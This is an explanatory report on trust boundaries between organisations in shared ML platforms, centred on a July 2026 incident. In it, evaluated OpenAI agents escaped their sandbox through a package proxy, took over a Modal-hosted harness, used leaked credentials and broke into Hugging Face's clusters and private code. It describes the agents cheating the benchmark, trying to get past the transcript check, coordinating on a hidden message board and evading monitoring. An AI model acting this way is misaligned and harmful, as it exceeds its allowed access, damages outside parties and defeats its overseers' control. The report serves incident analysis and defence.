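# Trust boundaries between organisations in shared machine-learning platforms, and why no single owner sees a chained attack

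## What are the trust boundaries in a shared machine-learning platform, and who owns each side?

Machine-learning research runs on computer systems owned by many organisations. A laboratory usually tests an AI model on its own machines, but it installs software that others publish, scores the model on a benchmark that a university group wrote, and downloads data from a public hub where anyone may upload. Each organisation secures its own system, with its own staff, rules and logs. An attacker can still move through several of these systems, using what it gained in one to enter the next, and no organisation is responsible for watching the whole path. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing moved this way from OpenAI's research network into Hugging Face, a company that runs a public hub for models and datasets.

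The *owner* of a system is the organisation that runs it, sets its rules and holds its logs. A *trust boundary* is a point where data, code or requests pass from one party's control to another's and must be accepted or rejected. Login pages and programs that open uploaded files are both trust boundaries. A *credential* is a password, token or key that a system accepts as proof of identity or permission. A *chained attack* is a series of steps, each using what the previous one gained. A step may depend on a *zero-day*, a software flaw that someone exploits before the vendor knows about it. *Telemetry* means the logs and measurements that a system records about its own activity. An *indicator* is a trace that can identify the same attack elsewhere, such as a hostname, an account name or the hash (a short fingerprint) of a stolen credential. *Correlation* means joining separate alerts into one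 description of the same event.

### One evaluation run, crossing by crossing

A laboratory that wants to measure how well a new model can attack software needs realistic tasks on which it can check whether the model succeeded. Two related benchmarks supply such tasks. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,507 historical flaws from 188 software projects. The agent gets a description of a flaw and the source code, and must write a test input that triggers the flaw. The input counts as a success if it crashes the old version of the program but not the repaired one.

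*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 harder tasks. In each, the agent starts with an input that triggers a flaw and must turn it into a working exploit that runs code with privileges the agent should not have. Of these tasks, 520 concern ordinary programs, 185 concern V8 (the JavaScript engine in Chromium-based browsers) and 193 concern the Linux kernel.

The agent, meaning the model and the tools it can operate, works in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment for untrusted code. OpenAI's technical report on the July incident describes a research environment that gave each run its own container. Inside, the agent could have a command shell, Python, a browser and a way to install packages. OpenAI controlled the network separately from the container, giving some workloads no internet access and others limited browsing. The laboratory owns both sides of the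 sandbox boundary. It trusts the container to confine the agent, and it can log nearly everything the agent does, including the model's written reasoning. ExploitGym's scoring depends on this kind of record, because a second AI agent reads the full transcript to judge whether the exploit used the intended flaw or an easier one.

Many tasks need extra software. Connecting the agent directly to the public package registries would give it a route to the internet, so a laboratory may use a *package proxy*, an internal server that fetches and stores packages for the sandboxed machines. OpenAI used JFrog's Artifactory. For their own ExploitGym experiments, Wang and colleagues instead used a filter that blocked all outside addresses except the Ubuntu and Python package repositories and the tools for building V8, partly for security and partly to stop agents from looking up answers on the web.

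A package proxy exists to provide *transitive access*, meaning access through an intermediary that may reach what the requester may not. The sandbox cannot contact a registry, but the proxy can, and it does so for any caller with a valid credential. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) points out that a package proxy is itself software with flaws and an internet connection, so an agent that takes it over gets its connection too. Anyone who chooses permitted destinations by asking what data could leak through each one will tend to miss this risk.

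The proxy's log should be easy to read, since GitLab describes the normal traffic as monotonous, with short connections, small downloads and requests that mostly succeed. Tracing a request to a particular run is harder, because many of OpenAI's workloads shared a single Artifactory credential by design. An investigator would have to match other details in the log, such as times and network addresses, against the sandbox's records. The operator of the registry that receives the request has even less information, because the request comes from the proxy and carries no sign of the evaluation behind it.

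The *benchmark host* is the party whose machines serve a benchmark's tasks or run its test harness, the program that receives and runs the agent's answers. This is often the laboratory itself. Inspect Evals' *CyberGym*, a ready-made version of the benchmark, starts one container each for the agent, the vulnerable program, the repaired program and a router that passes submissions to the two programs. All four run on the evaluator's own machines. The agent's container shares a network with the router but has no direct connection to the programs. It also has no internet access, so it needs no package proxy, but the agent can use only the tools already installed.

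Other people put a harness on the open internet. For example, a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had a CyberGym application running on Modal's machines. According to OpenAI, its address required no authentication. Leaving it open is risky because the harness has to run programs with known flaws on whatever input arrives, so security depends on the container around them. The host of such an application can log each submission and its output, but may not know who is sending the submissions or why.

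Inspect Evals downloads the CyberGym dataset, which is 236 GB in full, from Hugging Face if the evaluator does not already have a copy. ExploitGym took much of its material on ordinary programs from CyberGym, so files on Hugging Face can be relevant to both benchmarks. During a download, the laboratory trusts that the files are the ones the benchmark's authors published, and Hugging Face trusts the user's token. Hugging Face can record that an account downloaded a file, but it cannot see the purpose of the download.

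Users also upload datasets to the platform, where a service called the *dataset-ingestion pipeline* opens, converts and previews them. At Hugging Face, machines called dataset workers do this.

| Boundary | Owner of each side | What the owners take on trust | What each side can log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and sandbox | The laboratory owns both | The container holds the agent in, and the network rules bind it | Commands, results, the model's written reasoning, events on the host machine |
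| Sandbox and package proxy | The laboratory owns both; a vendor wrote the proxy | A request with a valid credential is a request for a package | Sandbox: the agent's command. Proxy: the request, the credential, the outcome |
| Package proxy and public registry | The laboratory; the registry's operator | The package is what its name says | Proxy: the outgoing fetch. Registry: a download by the proxy |
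| Agent and outside test harness | The laboratory; the benchmark host, on a cloud company's machines | A submission is an answer to a task, and the container confines its effects | Laboratory: what its agent sent. Host: submissions and outputs. Cloud company: use of its machines and network |
| Laboratory and dataset hub | The laboratory; the hub | The token belongs to whoever presents it, and the files are authentic | Laboratory: the download. Hub: account, file, time |
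| Uploader and dataset-ingestion pipeline | The uploader; the hub | The files and their settings describe data and do nothing else | Uploader: the upload. Hub: activity of its public interface and its workers |

The last column lists what each position allows an owner to record, which may be more than the owner keeps or reads. The hub's entry is based on direct evidence from a Hugging Face timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), in which the company says it worked with logs from its dataset-processing machines, its programming interface and the pods (groups of containers) that ran the service. The entries for the registry and the cloud company are inferences from what those parties handle.

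A laboratory can log its own side of five of these six crossings, while a hub can log two crossings and a registry one. The laboratory's transcript also covers what the agent does through other people's machines, as long as the agent itself keeps running in the laboratory's sandbox.

### Why a dataset is closer to a program than to a document

A public hub is meant to accept files from strangers. It could store them unopened, but to show visitors the first rows of a table or let them search it, the hub has to run software that reads the file. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) calls the data-processing pipeline the place where AI platforms are "uniquely exposed".

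A stranger who uploads a dataset to a hub supplies both its content and the settings that govern how the hub's software builds it. Hugging Face's *Datasets documentation* defines a dataset as a directory with data files and a card, a text file whose header sets out the dataset's configurations. A loading function then builds the dataset according to those configurations. Software does much less to display a plain text document. The difference is one of degree, since office documents can carry macros, but a dataset with several files, formats and configurations is closer to a program than to plain text.

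Hugging Face's `datasets` library used to be able to run code that came with a dataset. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, recounts how the developers restricted this step by step until version 4.0.0 removed the option in July 2025. Data formats and settings files remain a less obvious risk, because they may have features powerful enough to do harm.

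Both flaws in the July 2026 intrusion were in this area. Hugging Face at first listed them as a loader that ran remote code and a template injection, in which software executes text that it should only have inserted into a template. The fuller timeline in Schneier instead describes the loader flaw as file disclosure. A dataset could refer to files outside itself, and the worker returned the contents of its own local files. Both flaws were in the same loader, which followed the dataset's configuration. The worker also had production secrets in its environment, so a stranger's file was already inside the trust boundary by the time the software interpreted it.

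### Vendor, operator, cloud company, customer

Up to four parties could be called the owner of a system. The *vendor* writes the software and can fix its code. The *operator* runs a particular installation, chooses its settings, issues its credentials and keeps its logs. The *cloud company* rents out the machine and keeps its customers separate. The *customer* runs an application on that machine and decides who may reach it, so the customer is generally that application's operator. "Owner", as defined above, means the operator.

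Artifactory shows why vendor and operator need separate names. JFrog wrote the software, but OpenAI hosted the copy that its agents used, which OpenAI notes was separate from JFrog's cloud service of the same name. JFrog would be both vendor and operator of the cloud service, whereas OpenAI operated the self-hosted copy. When OpenAI found in early July that agents had compromised the server, it could take the server offline, withdraw the shared credential from new workloads and block the vulnerable paths without asking anyone. It could not repair the product for other users, so it reported the flaw to JFrog. Willison (2026) later counted eight separate flaws in JFrog's release notes that JFrog credited to OpenAI staff. The logs of a self-hosted server ordinarily stay with its operator, so the vendor relies on the operator to report an attack.

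The Modal case shows the boundary between a cloud company and its customer. *How OpenAI's rogue agent compromised a customer at a second tech firm* (Khaleej Times, 2026), a Reuters story, reports that Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, attributed the break-in to vulnerable code written by a customer and denied that anyone had compromised Modal's platform or its isolation. Modal has an obvious interest in saying this, but its explanation matches OpenAI's account, in which the agent gained full control inside the customer's container but did not break the platform underneath. A cloud company can therefore report truthfully that its isolation held even while an attacker uses one of its machines as a base. Isolation protects the company's other customers. Each customer decides whether its own application should accept requests from the whole internet, and written divisions of such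 duties, known as shared responsibility models, usually assign that decision to the customer.

One organisation can hold several roles at once. Hugging Face develops the `datasets` library, operates the workers that process uploads, and rents capacity from public clouds as a customer. OpenAI operated Artifactory and was also a customer of Hugging Face. OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face about the intrusion on 17 July, as a customer asking whether its own data had been affected.

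A benchmark's authors are in a position much like a vendor's. Two OpenAI employees co-authored the ExploitGym paper, but OpenAI ran the July evaluation on its own infrastructure. The benchmark's maintainers and their machines had no part in deploying or operating the evaluation, according to Hugging Face's timeline, as quoted by Schneier.

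## How did one attack pass through several owners' systems in July 2026?

Between 8 and 13 July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI reached the internet through the company's package proxy, took over a benchmark application on Modal's machines, stored files in a stranger's account at a third company, and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Some of these steps exploited software flaws, while others needed only a leaked password or token.

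Three investigations describe the attack. Hugging Face published *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) on 27 July, drawing largely on logs it recovered from the machine at Modal. OpenAI published its technical report in August. Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 agent transcripts there for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. All times below are in UTC.

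### A test with impossible tasks

Each ExploitGym task asks the agent to capture a *flag*, a short piece of data that proves it broke into the target program, and to do so through one specified flaw. Some tasks are impossible because nobody can turn the specified flaw into a working exploit. The benchmark's creators did not intend this, but it is hard to tell in advance whether a flaw is exploitable. Wijk and colleagues report that the creators estimate 30 to 40% of the target programs have this problem. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Those tasks make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

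OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on the benchmark from 7 July, some with budgets large enough to run for days. OpenAI had meant to isolate the runs from one another, but agents in separate runs shared findings through the package proxy. About 1,200 agents had communicated this way by 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face could not see into OpenAI's network and refers to the attacker as a single agent. Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95% of the agents to an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, without its usual cybersecurity safeguards.

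All three investigations conclude that the agents were trying to cheat on the evaluation, but they differ on what the agents hoped to find at Hugging Face. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test solutions, and OpenAI writes that agents looked for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think most agents wanted to understand the scorer, the program that decides whether an attempt passes. Many agents had already concluded that their task was impossible, so a stolen solution would have been little use to them.

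Within hours of first making contact, the agents had also worked out how the benchmark generates its flags and could produce the right one for any task. They did not just submit the flag, because they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a second AI to check their transcripts for the intended flaw. Much of the attack was an effort to get past this check. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI was not running the check, and an agent could have passed by submitting the flag.

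The transcripts are better evidence of the agents' motives than Hugging Face's logs because they include the agents' written reasoning. But they were too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that had taken part in the attack, do most of the reading. Wijk and colleagues warn that they may have missed errors or even deception in its analysis.

### The package proxy, May to early July

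OpenAI relied on the package proxy to fetch only software packages, and the credential its workloads shared was meant to be read-only. On 8 May, during a training run, an agent received a spreadsheet task with links to Google Drive but had no internet connection to open them. It tried *server-side request forgery*, an attack that gets a server to send a request on the attacker's behalf. The attempt failed, but on 26 May other agents succeeded, and the proxy began to relay their requests to outside addresses.

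On the same day, agents in an unrelated workload reached Hugging Face by another route, a cache that OpenAI provided for controlled web access. They found six exposed Hugging Face user tokens and used them to create a repository and run a small relay program on the hub. Agents had therefore written to Hugging Face with other people's tokens more than six weeks before the July intrusion, though OpenAI has no evidence that the two events are connected.

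On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run took control of the proxy. A flaw in how it renewed access tokens let them exchange the shared credential for an administrator's. They created administrator accounts and installed plugins that ran commands on the server. Their activity overloaded the proxy on 4 July, and OpenAI took it offline the next day. A rebuilt version went into service at 01:16 on 6 July.

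The rebuild replaced the server and removed the agents' accounts, but it could not undo the training that OpenAI had already done. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face*, reconstructed the dates from a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. The training run for the persistent research model began on 11 June, sixteen days after agents first got out through the proxy. OpenAI confirms that this model trained while the route to the internet was open. Its later review of one of the training runs found that agents probed the surrounding infrastructure more and more as training went on, and that some of this probing earned them reward.

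### 8 July: through the rebuilt proxy

On 6 July, agents tried three times to reach outside addresses through the new proxy and failed each time. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July, agents reached the public bug tracker of Chromium, the open-source browser project. By then the rebuilt server had been in service for just under 47 hours, and the agents had found another zero-day in the same product.

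OpenAI was relying on the network rules around the sandbox and the proxy's restriction to package requests. On 9 July two agents separately broke out of their containers and gained *root* (full administrative control) on the virtual machine underneath. One of them then tried to connect to the internet directly, and the network rules blocked it as intended. The agent sent its requests through the proxy instead, because the proxy still had its own internet connection.

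This let the agents send requests to public websites and read the replies, but only in forms that the proxy would handle. They extended what it could do by using two public web tools as further relays, one for testing web requests and one for taking screenshots. Even so, this was much less convenient than a machine with an ordinary internet connection.

### 9 July: the CyberGym application on Modal

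The CyberGym application that a Modal customer had put on the open internet provided such a machine. Its operator relied on the container to limit what a submission could do. A code-execution flaw in the test harness let agents run their own commands, at first only one per submission. By 20:16 that evening, two agents had an interactive session with root access inside the container.

The sources disagree about some details. OpenAI puts the first code execution at 08:30 and the first confirmed root access at 11:34. Hugging Face puts commands with root access at 04:01, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze. Hugging Face had logs from the container itself, which may explain the earlier time. OpenAI also says the application required no authentication, but lists an API key for it among the things that agents shared that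 morning. Willison says the application had a weak key.

The container became a control, staging and egress (outgoing traffic) base, as Hugging Face calls it in the passage that Schneier quotes. Agents could run programs there and contact any site without sending each request through OpenAI's proxy. The container had no direct network path to Hugging Face's cluster, so controlling it did not by itself give access to anything at Hugging Face.

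### 9 July: a leaked password at Organization 1

The agents also needed somewhere to keep files. At 18:14 on 9 July, one of them found a credential in a public archive of posts from Pastebin, a site where people share text. The credential belonged to a customer of Organization 1, OpenAI's name for a company that stores software packages and container images. Forty-five minutes later, an agent uploaded a container image to the customer's account.

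The storage company relied on the credential to identify the account holder. The credential was valid, and no software flaw was involved. Until 13 July the agents used the account to store credentials, replies from other services, and files for attacks on Hugging Face and OpenAI's proxy. OpenAI has found no evidence that they affected Organization 1 beyond this account.

Files from the account also travelled back into OpenAI's network through the package proxy. Starting on 9 July, agents used a caching flaw to make the proxy store an image from the Organization 1 account under the name of a trusted CyberGym image. OpenAI confirmed the substitution but found no sign that any workload ran the false image. On 13 July the proxy fetched a software package that agents had placed in the account and processed it unsafely, which let the agents run code on the proxy and steal the key that signs its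 access tokens. The key gave them administrator access again, a week after the rebuild. OpenAI regards its agents' attacks on its own infrastructure as separate from the chain that led to Hugging Face, although the agents used the same account in both.

### 10 July: user tokens for Hugging Face

The agents became interested in Hugging Face after one of them noticed, at about 08:00 on 9 July, that the hub held a dataset of records of another developer's model, GLM-5, attempting CyberGym tasks. The dataset's publisher approved readers individually, so the agent asked whether any other agents had Hugging Face credentials. Such records could show how a scorer had treated earlier attempts, which fits Wijk and colleagues' view that the agents wanted clues about scoring.

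At about 09:40 on 10 July, an agent found working user tokens in a public dataset on Hugging Face. OpenAI counts 14 valid tokens with write permission, while Wijk and colleagues mention two working credentials. Neither explains the difference, but it matters little for the attack because one account with write permission was enough to upload a dataset.

Hugging Face relied on each token to identify its user, as Organization 1 had done with its customer's credential. An agent using a leaked token therefore had the same permissions on the hub as the person who had leaked it. For the rest of the day, many agents behaved much like ordinary users. They tried to create accounts and asked for access to private datasets, and a few publishers approved their requests. Hugging Face rejected some agents as bots because they were connecting from an OpenAI server.

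### 11 July: from an uploaded dataset to a cluster

Hugging Face relied on its loading software to keep an uploaded dataset from reaching anything on the worker that opened it. The software checked remote addresses against a list of permitted ones, but according to noze the check did not cover local files. At 04:35 on 11 July an agent uploaded a dataset that exploited this file-disclosure flaw. Three minutes later the agent asked the hub for a preview. A production worker opened the dataset and returned its own settings, including credentials for Hugging Face's production systems.

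Until this discovery, the agents could read files at Hugging Face but not run commands there. The discovery drew in most of the agents that were in contact with one another, about 20% of which had already been working on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90% of the 533 agents active in this period went on to join the attack.

At 16:07 an agent used the template-injection flaw in the same loader to run a command on a worker. Other agents repeated this across the service. To control the workers, agents put instructions in a public dataset on Hugging Face, and a program on each worker collected them and uploaded the results to the same place. Hugging Face's ordinary upload and download functions carried the traffic, so the agents did not need a direct connection to the workers.

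The workers ran in a *cluster*, a group of machines managed together by Kubernetes, a program for running containers. Credentials on the workers gave the agents access to the underlying machines and then to the cluster's management system. Shortly before midnight, an agent read a secret belonging to the tool Hugging Face uses to manage access to its clusters, and used it to list about 54 destinations. OpenAI estimates that the agents went from one worker to administrative access in several clusters in under 13 hours. In most of the later steps inside Hugging Face, the agents used valid credentials they had stolen or new ones they had made with stolen signing keys.

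### 12 and 13 July: private files and source code

The theft of one private file on 12 July involved nearly every system in the chain. The file, 731 MB of CyberGym material, was stored in a Hugging Face user's account. An agent working in the container at Modal downloaded it using a token forged with Hugging Face's own signing material. A few hours later, at 17:28, an agent downloaded the same file into OpenAI's research environment through the package proxy. Hugging Face's storage service accepted the token because its signature was valid, and the proxy fetched the file because it was built to fetch files for sandboxed machines.

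That night the agents connected a Modal container to Hugging Face's internal network. The cluster's secrets included a key for Hugging Face's *virtual private network* (VPN), which lets enrolled machines reach internal services from elsewhere. At 22:59 the agents used the key to enrol the container, which a stranger had rented from Modal. According to noze, the container could then reach 181 other enrolled devices.

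Hugging Face relied on the VPN to keep outsiders away from its source code. By 00:50 on 13 July, agents had used the connection to download four private code repositories. They also made a change on a branch (a separate working copy) of a private repository and opened a draft request to merge the change. This started an automated test that ran their code. The request closed without a merge or a release, and the branch no longer exists.

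Most of the agents had stopped by then. At about 01:30 on 12 July a large share of them ended at the same moment, including those that had coordinated the attack. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process killed them but do not know which one. The theft of the 731 MB file and the source code came afterwards, so it did not depend on hundreds of agents working at once. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on 13 July.

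### What the agents reached

The affected parties have described the limits of the damage to their own systems, except for Organization 1 and Modal's customer. OpenAI gave the account for those two.

| Owner | What the agents reached | What they did not affect, according to these accounts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The package proxy, as administrators, and on 19 July a cluster in the research environment | Customer data and products |
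| Modal's customer | Root access in one container | No limit stated inside the container |
| Modal | Nothing beyond that customer's container | The platform and the isolation between customers |
| Organization 1 | One user's account | Its other data and systems |
| Hugging Face | 41 dataset workers, administrator-level access to a cluster, production credentials, four private code repositories, five customer datasets | Other customer models, datasets, Spaces (hosted applications) and packages |

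The numbers for Hugging Face come from more than one investigation, and some are minimums. OpenAI's summary mentions administrator-level access to one cluster, a privileged container in another, and root on at least one machine. noze, summarising Hugging Face's timeline, reports that one stolen credential gave access to several clusters and that the agents spread across eleven machines. The credentials they collected included production database passwords, tokens for the company's messaging platform and dozens of keys for third-party services. Those keys could have let the attack continue into other owners' systems.

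Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an animated replay that accompanies the written timeline, puts the exact number at 17,613. The first took place at 02:28 on 9 July and the last at 14:14 on 13 July, a span of about four and a half days, of which the agents spent roughly two and a half inside Hugging Face. noze gives the count for each day:

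| Day | Actions recovered | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving the sandbox and setting up the base at Modal |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Searching for information and ways in |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Entering Hugging Face and spreading through its clusters |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Using stolen credentials on the internal network |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, trying to keep access, cleaning up |

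Most of these actions achieved nothing. In an excerpt skybrian posted from *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face writes that the agent tested many paths that failed and kept returning to earlier leads. The total is also incomplete. Hugging Face reconstructed it by matching logs in the Modal container to its own, so it probably omits much of what agents did by other routes, and it leaves out the weeks of activity at OpenAI's proxy.

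It is less clear whether the agents obtained any solutions. The excerpt that skybrian posted describes the five customer datasets as containing challenge solutions for ExploitGym and CyberGym. In the version that Schneier quotes, the datasets' names and files only "suggest a connection" to those challenges and solutions. Hugging Face found that the only other customer records the agents read were operational data about search queries. The agents also read, but did not alter, the internal database behind its dataset service, and Hugging Face found no sign of bulk copying from it.

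These findings cover only the customer content the agents took. The source code and most of the credentials they took belonged to Hugging Face itself. Dubach adds in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the lack of bulk extraction in the reviewed logs does not prove that no data left. Some private data did leave the accounts where it belonged. OpenAI describes agents copying rows from a private dataset into a public one, and uploading a private 16 MB CyberGym archive to another public dataset in encrypted pieces.

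Hugging Face's software supply chain, the code and packages that its users install, appears to have escaped harm. In its first disclosure, on 16 July, Hugging Face reported that it had checked its published packages and container images and found them clean. It acknowledged in its later timeline that the agents had been able to write to its source code, but said its review had found no unauthorised changes. OpenAI writes, however, that agents did modify a private repository. Both accounts can be true if the review covered only the code that remained after the agents' branch was gone.

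## What did each owner see, and when did they connect it?

In late May, OpenAI had the earliest evidence of what its agents were doing. Hugging Face was the first to cut them off, on 13 July. Neither company knew the other was dealing with the same agents until 20 July, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them.

| Date | Owner | Alert, decision or disclosure |
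|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | OpenAI | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of disallowed internet access |
| 27 June | OpenAI | A monitoring tool flags a network scan. On-call staff trace it to an ExploitGym run and advise that they need not stop the run |
| 4–5 July | OpenAI | The package proxy fails. Responders find that an intruder has administrator control and take it offline |
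| 7 July | OpenAI | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face | Security software links signs of an intrusion but does not page the on-call team. Staff later cut the agents off |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | Discloses the intrusion without knowing its source |
| 17 July | OpenAI | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | OpenAI | An alert at 12:03 starts a new investigation. Responders begin stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37 |
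| 20 July | Both | The companies match their evidence |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Discloses its role |
| 28 July | Modal | Confirms that an agent broke into a customer's application |

### OpenAI's warnings in May, June and July

Agents had been writing files to OpenAI's package proxy since at least 20 April. On 12 May, one of them left a note there asking for a file it needed for its task. Other agents found such notes and began to answer them, creating what OpenAI calls a message board. The agents did not need to exploit a software flaw to build it, because their shared credential let them write files.

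Around 26 May, when agents first reached the internet through the proxy, an internal team noticed cases of disallowed internet access and an agent using the message board. Agents relied on both again in July. OpenAI does not identify the team or describe what it did next. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's summary of the technical report, states that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

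The next warning came on 27 June, a day after agents had taken control of the proxy. A monitoring tool detected a port sweep, a scan of many machines for services that accept connections. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the proxy as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue.

OpenAI does not give the responders' reasons. ExploitGym agents are supposed to hack things, so the responders may have taken the scan for a test that had strayed a little. But they had already established that agents were working through a server meant only to deliver packages.

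When the proxy failed a week later, responders found the agents' administrator account and plugins but treated the problem as one compromised server. OpenAI believed that rebuilding and patching the server had worked, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), and it resumed cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

One group at OpenAI had seen the message board in May and another had described it in June, but the leaders responsible for the July response knew of neither finding. OpenAI held all of this evidence, so it could have connected the findings without any sharing between companies. The rebuild erased the message board only as a side effect, and agents created a new one on 8 July. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

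### No alert between 7 and 19 July

OpenAI lists no alert for the twelve days after it resumed the evaluations, although evidence accumulated throughout. Wijk and colleagues found that agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the new message board between 8 and 13 July. Other possible warnings were the direct connection that the network rules blocked on 9 July and the proxy's requests to sites unrelated to software packages.

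The agents' transcripts were even more explicit. In one, an agent wrote that it was attacking Hugging Face with a leaked token and that this was "arguably unauthorized". OpenAI had been monitoring its models' written reasoning, but mainly for models that staff used for coding rather than for research runs. Its monitoring systems failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

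The alert on 19 July had no obvious connection to Hugging Face. A monitoring tool had flagged unusual requests involving identities and permissions on the package proxy. OpenAI attributes the alert to a renewed attack by its agents on its own infrastructure. That day, agents running on a different internal model found signing-key material that the agents of 13 July had left in the proxy's cache. They used it to make themselves administrators again.

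Agents kept gaining access while responders investigated. At 14:43 the agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets from an OpenAI storage service, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. In the first hours of 20 July they removed 22 agent-created administrator accounts and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages.

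### Hugging Face's software joined the signals but did not page anyone

Some of Hugging Face's controls worked, and the agents' attempts that they blocked were potential warnings. According to Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, the dataset loader rejected an early attempt to make a worker contact one of the cloud provider's internal addresses. Dubach reports that other controls denied 84 operations on stores of credentials and cluster keys.

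Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security telemetry. Its 16 July disclosure credited this system with detecting the intrusion by correlating signals. Its fuller timeline, published on 27 July, also reported a failure by the system. According to ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026), which summarises the timeline, an AI security agent combined signals from several layers into coherent signs of an attack, but the system misjudged their severity and did not page the on-call team. Hatagale reads the timeline the same way and calls the problem "an escalation bug, not a blind spot".

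noze reads it differently, concluding that correlation itself was missing and that the pieces never formed a single picture during the attack. The first reading is more likely, because it agrees with Hugging Face's own disclosure. The two may also describe one failure from different positions. If the software had joined the signals but paged nobody, the staff still had no single picture.

Hugging Face probably lost much of a weekend because no responder was paged. The agents entered on Saturday 11 July. On Thursday 16 July Hugging Face wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests that its staff became aware of it around Monday 13 July. One improvement it announced was that a serious alert would now reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Neither ZenML nor Hatagale gives a figure for the lost time. OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July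 also fell on weekends, although OpenAI does not mention this as a factor.

Once the staff were involved, they identified the dataset loader as the way in, shut it down and cut the agents' access to the internal network. They also worked with the cloud company Modal to shut down the container it hosted. According to noze, the last recorded action came after Hugging Face had cut network access.

Working out what had happened was harder than stopping it. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face as saying that the successful steps were "hidden inside the noise" of thousands of failed ones. The agents had also encoded much of what they stole. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators recovered after working out the encoding.

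Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack code. It switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model that it could run on its own machines. Hugging Face reports that the analysis took hours rather than the usual days.

On 16 July Hugging Face still had not identified the attacker and did not know which model had driven the agents. It suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an unrestricted open model. It did not mention that the intrusion might have come from a laboratory's own test. By then it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

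### What Modal, its customer and Organization 1 could see

According to the passage Schneier quotes, Hugging Face retrieved the agents' logs from the container at Modal while trying to stop the intrusion. The earliest action it recovered came about 50 hours before the first Hugging Face worker exposed its settings. During those two days, the most useful evidence outside OpenAI was on a machine whose operator had no known connection to either company's investigation.

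Modal's customer ran the application, so it could have seen submissions that contained commands instead of ordinary test inputs. Modal could presumably see the container's outgoing traffic. According to OpenAI, that traffic included requests to outside services with leaked credentials, short-lived tunnels and results posted through public paste sites. OpenAI mentions no alert from Modal or the customer. A public test harness exists to run strangers' code, so unusual activity inside it may not have stood out.

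The customer remains unidentified. According to Dubach, Hugging Face corrected its timeline on 30 July to say that an unknown third party had deployed the application, and that the application had an access point that the original CyberGym software does not provide. Modal publicly confirmed the break-in on 28 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026).

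Hugging Face puts the first root access in that container at 04:01 on 9 July, and OpenAI puts it at 11:34. The earlier time is more likely because it fits OpenAI's own timeline, which records an agent sharing a full method of attack at 03:32. The method may have been untested at that point, however.

Organization 1 had less reason for suspicion, because the agents uploaded their files with a customer's valid credential. The customer could have noticed unfamiliar files, but Organization 1 could have recognized them as unusual only if it knew what that customer normally stored. OpenAI's report mentions no warning from either.

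At least some of these files were public, and they stayed available until OpenAI's responders had them preserved and removed, a process that began shortly after the alert of 19 July. During the week after the attack, anyone who knew the account's name could have read evidence that both companies needed.

### The match on 20 July

OpenAI and Hugging Face had been in contact before they realised they were investigating the same attack. OpenAI says it enquired as a customer on 17 July, the day after the public disclosure, but Willison's timeline of the company's Black Hat talk lists the contact under 16 July. The 17 July date is safer because the technical report is the more formal source and dates the disclosure and the contact separately.

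That exchange did not link the two cases. Hugging Face had extracted indicators from its logs by 16 July but published none in its disclosure. There it described a malicious dataset and a swarm of agents working from short-lived sandboxes, possibly built on a tool for security research. Someone who had worked on OpenAI's proxy incident might have recognised the pattern, but OpenAI does not say whether the people who contacted Hugging Face knew about that incident.

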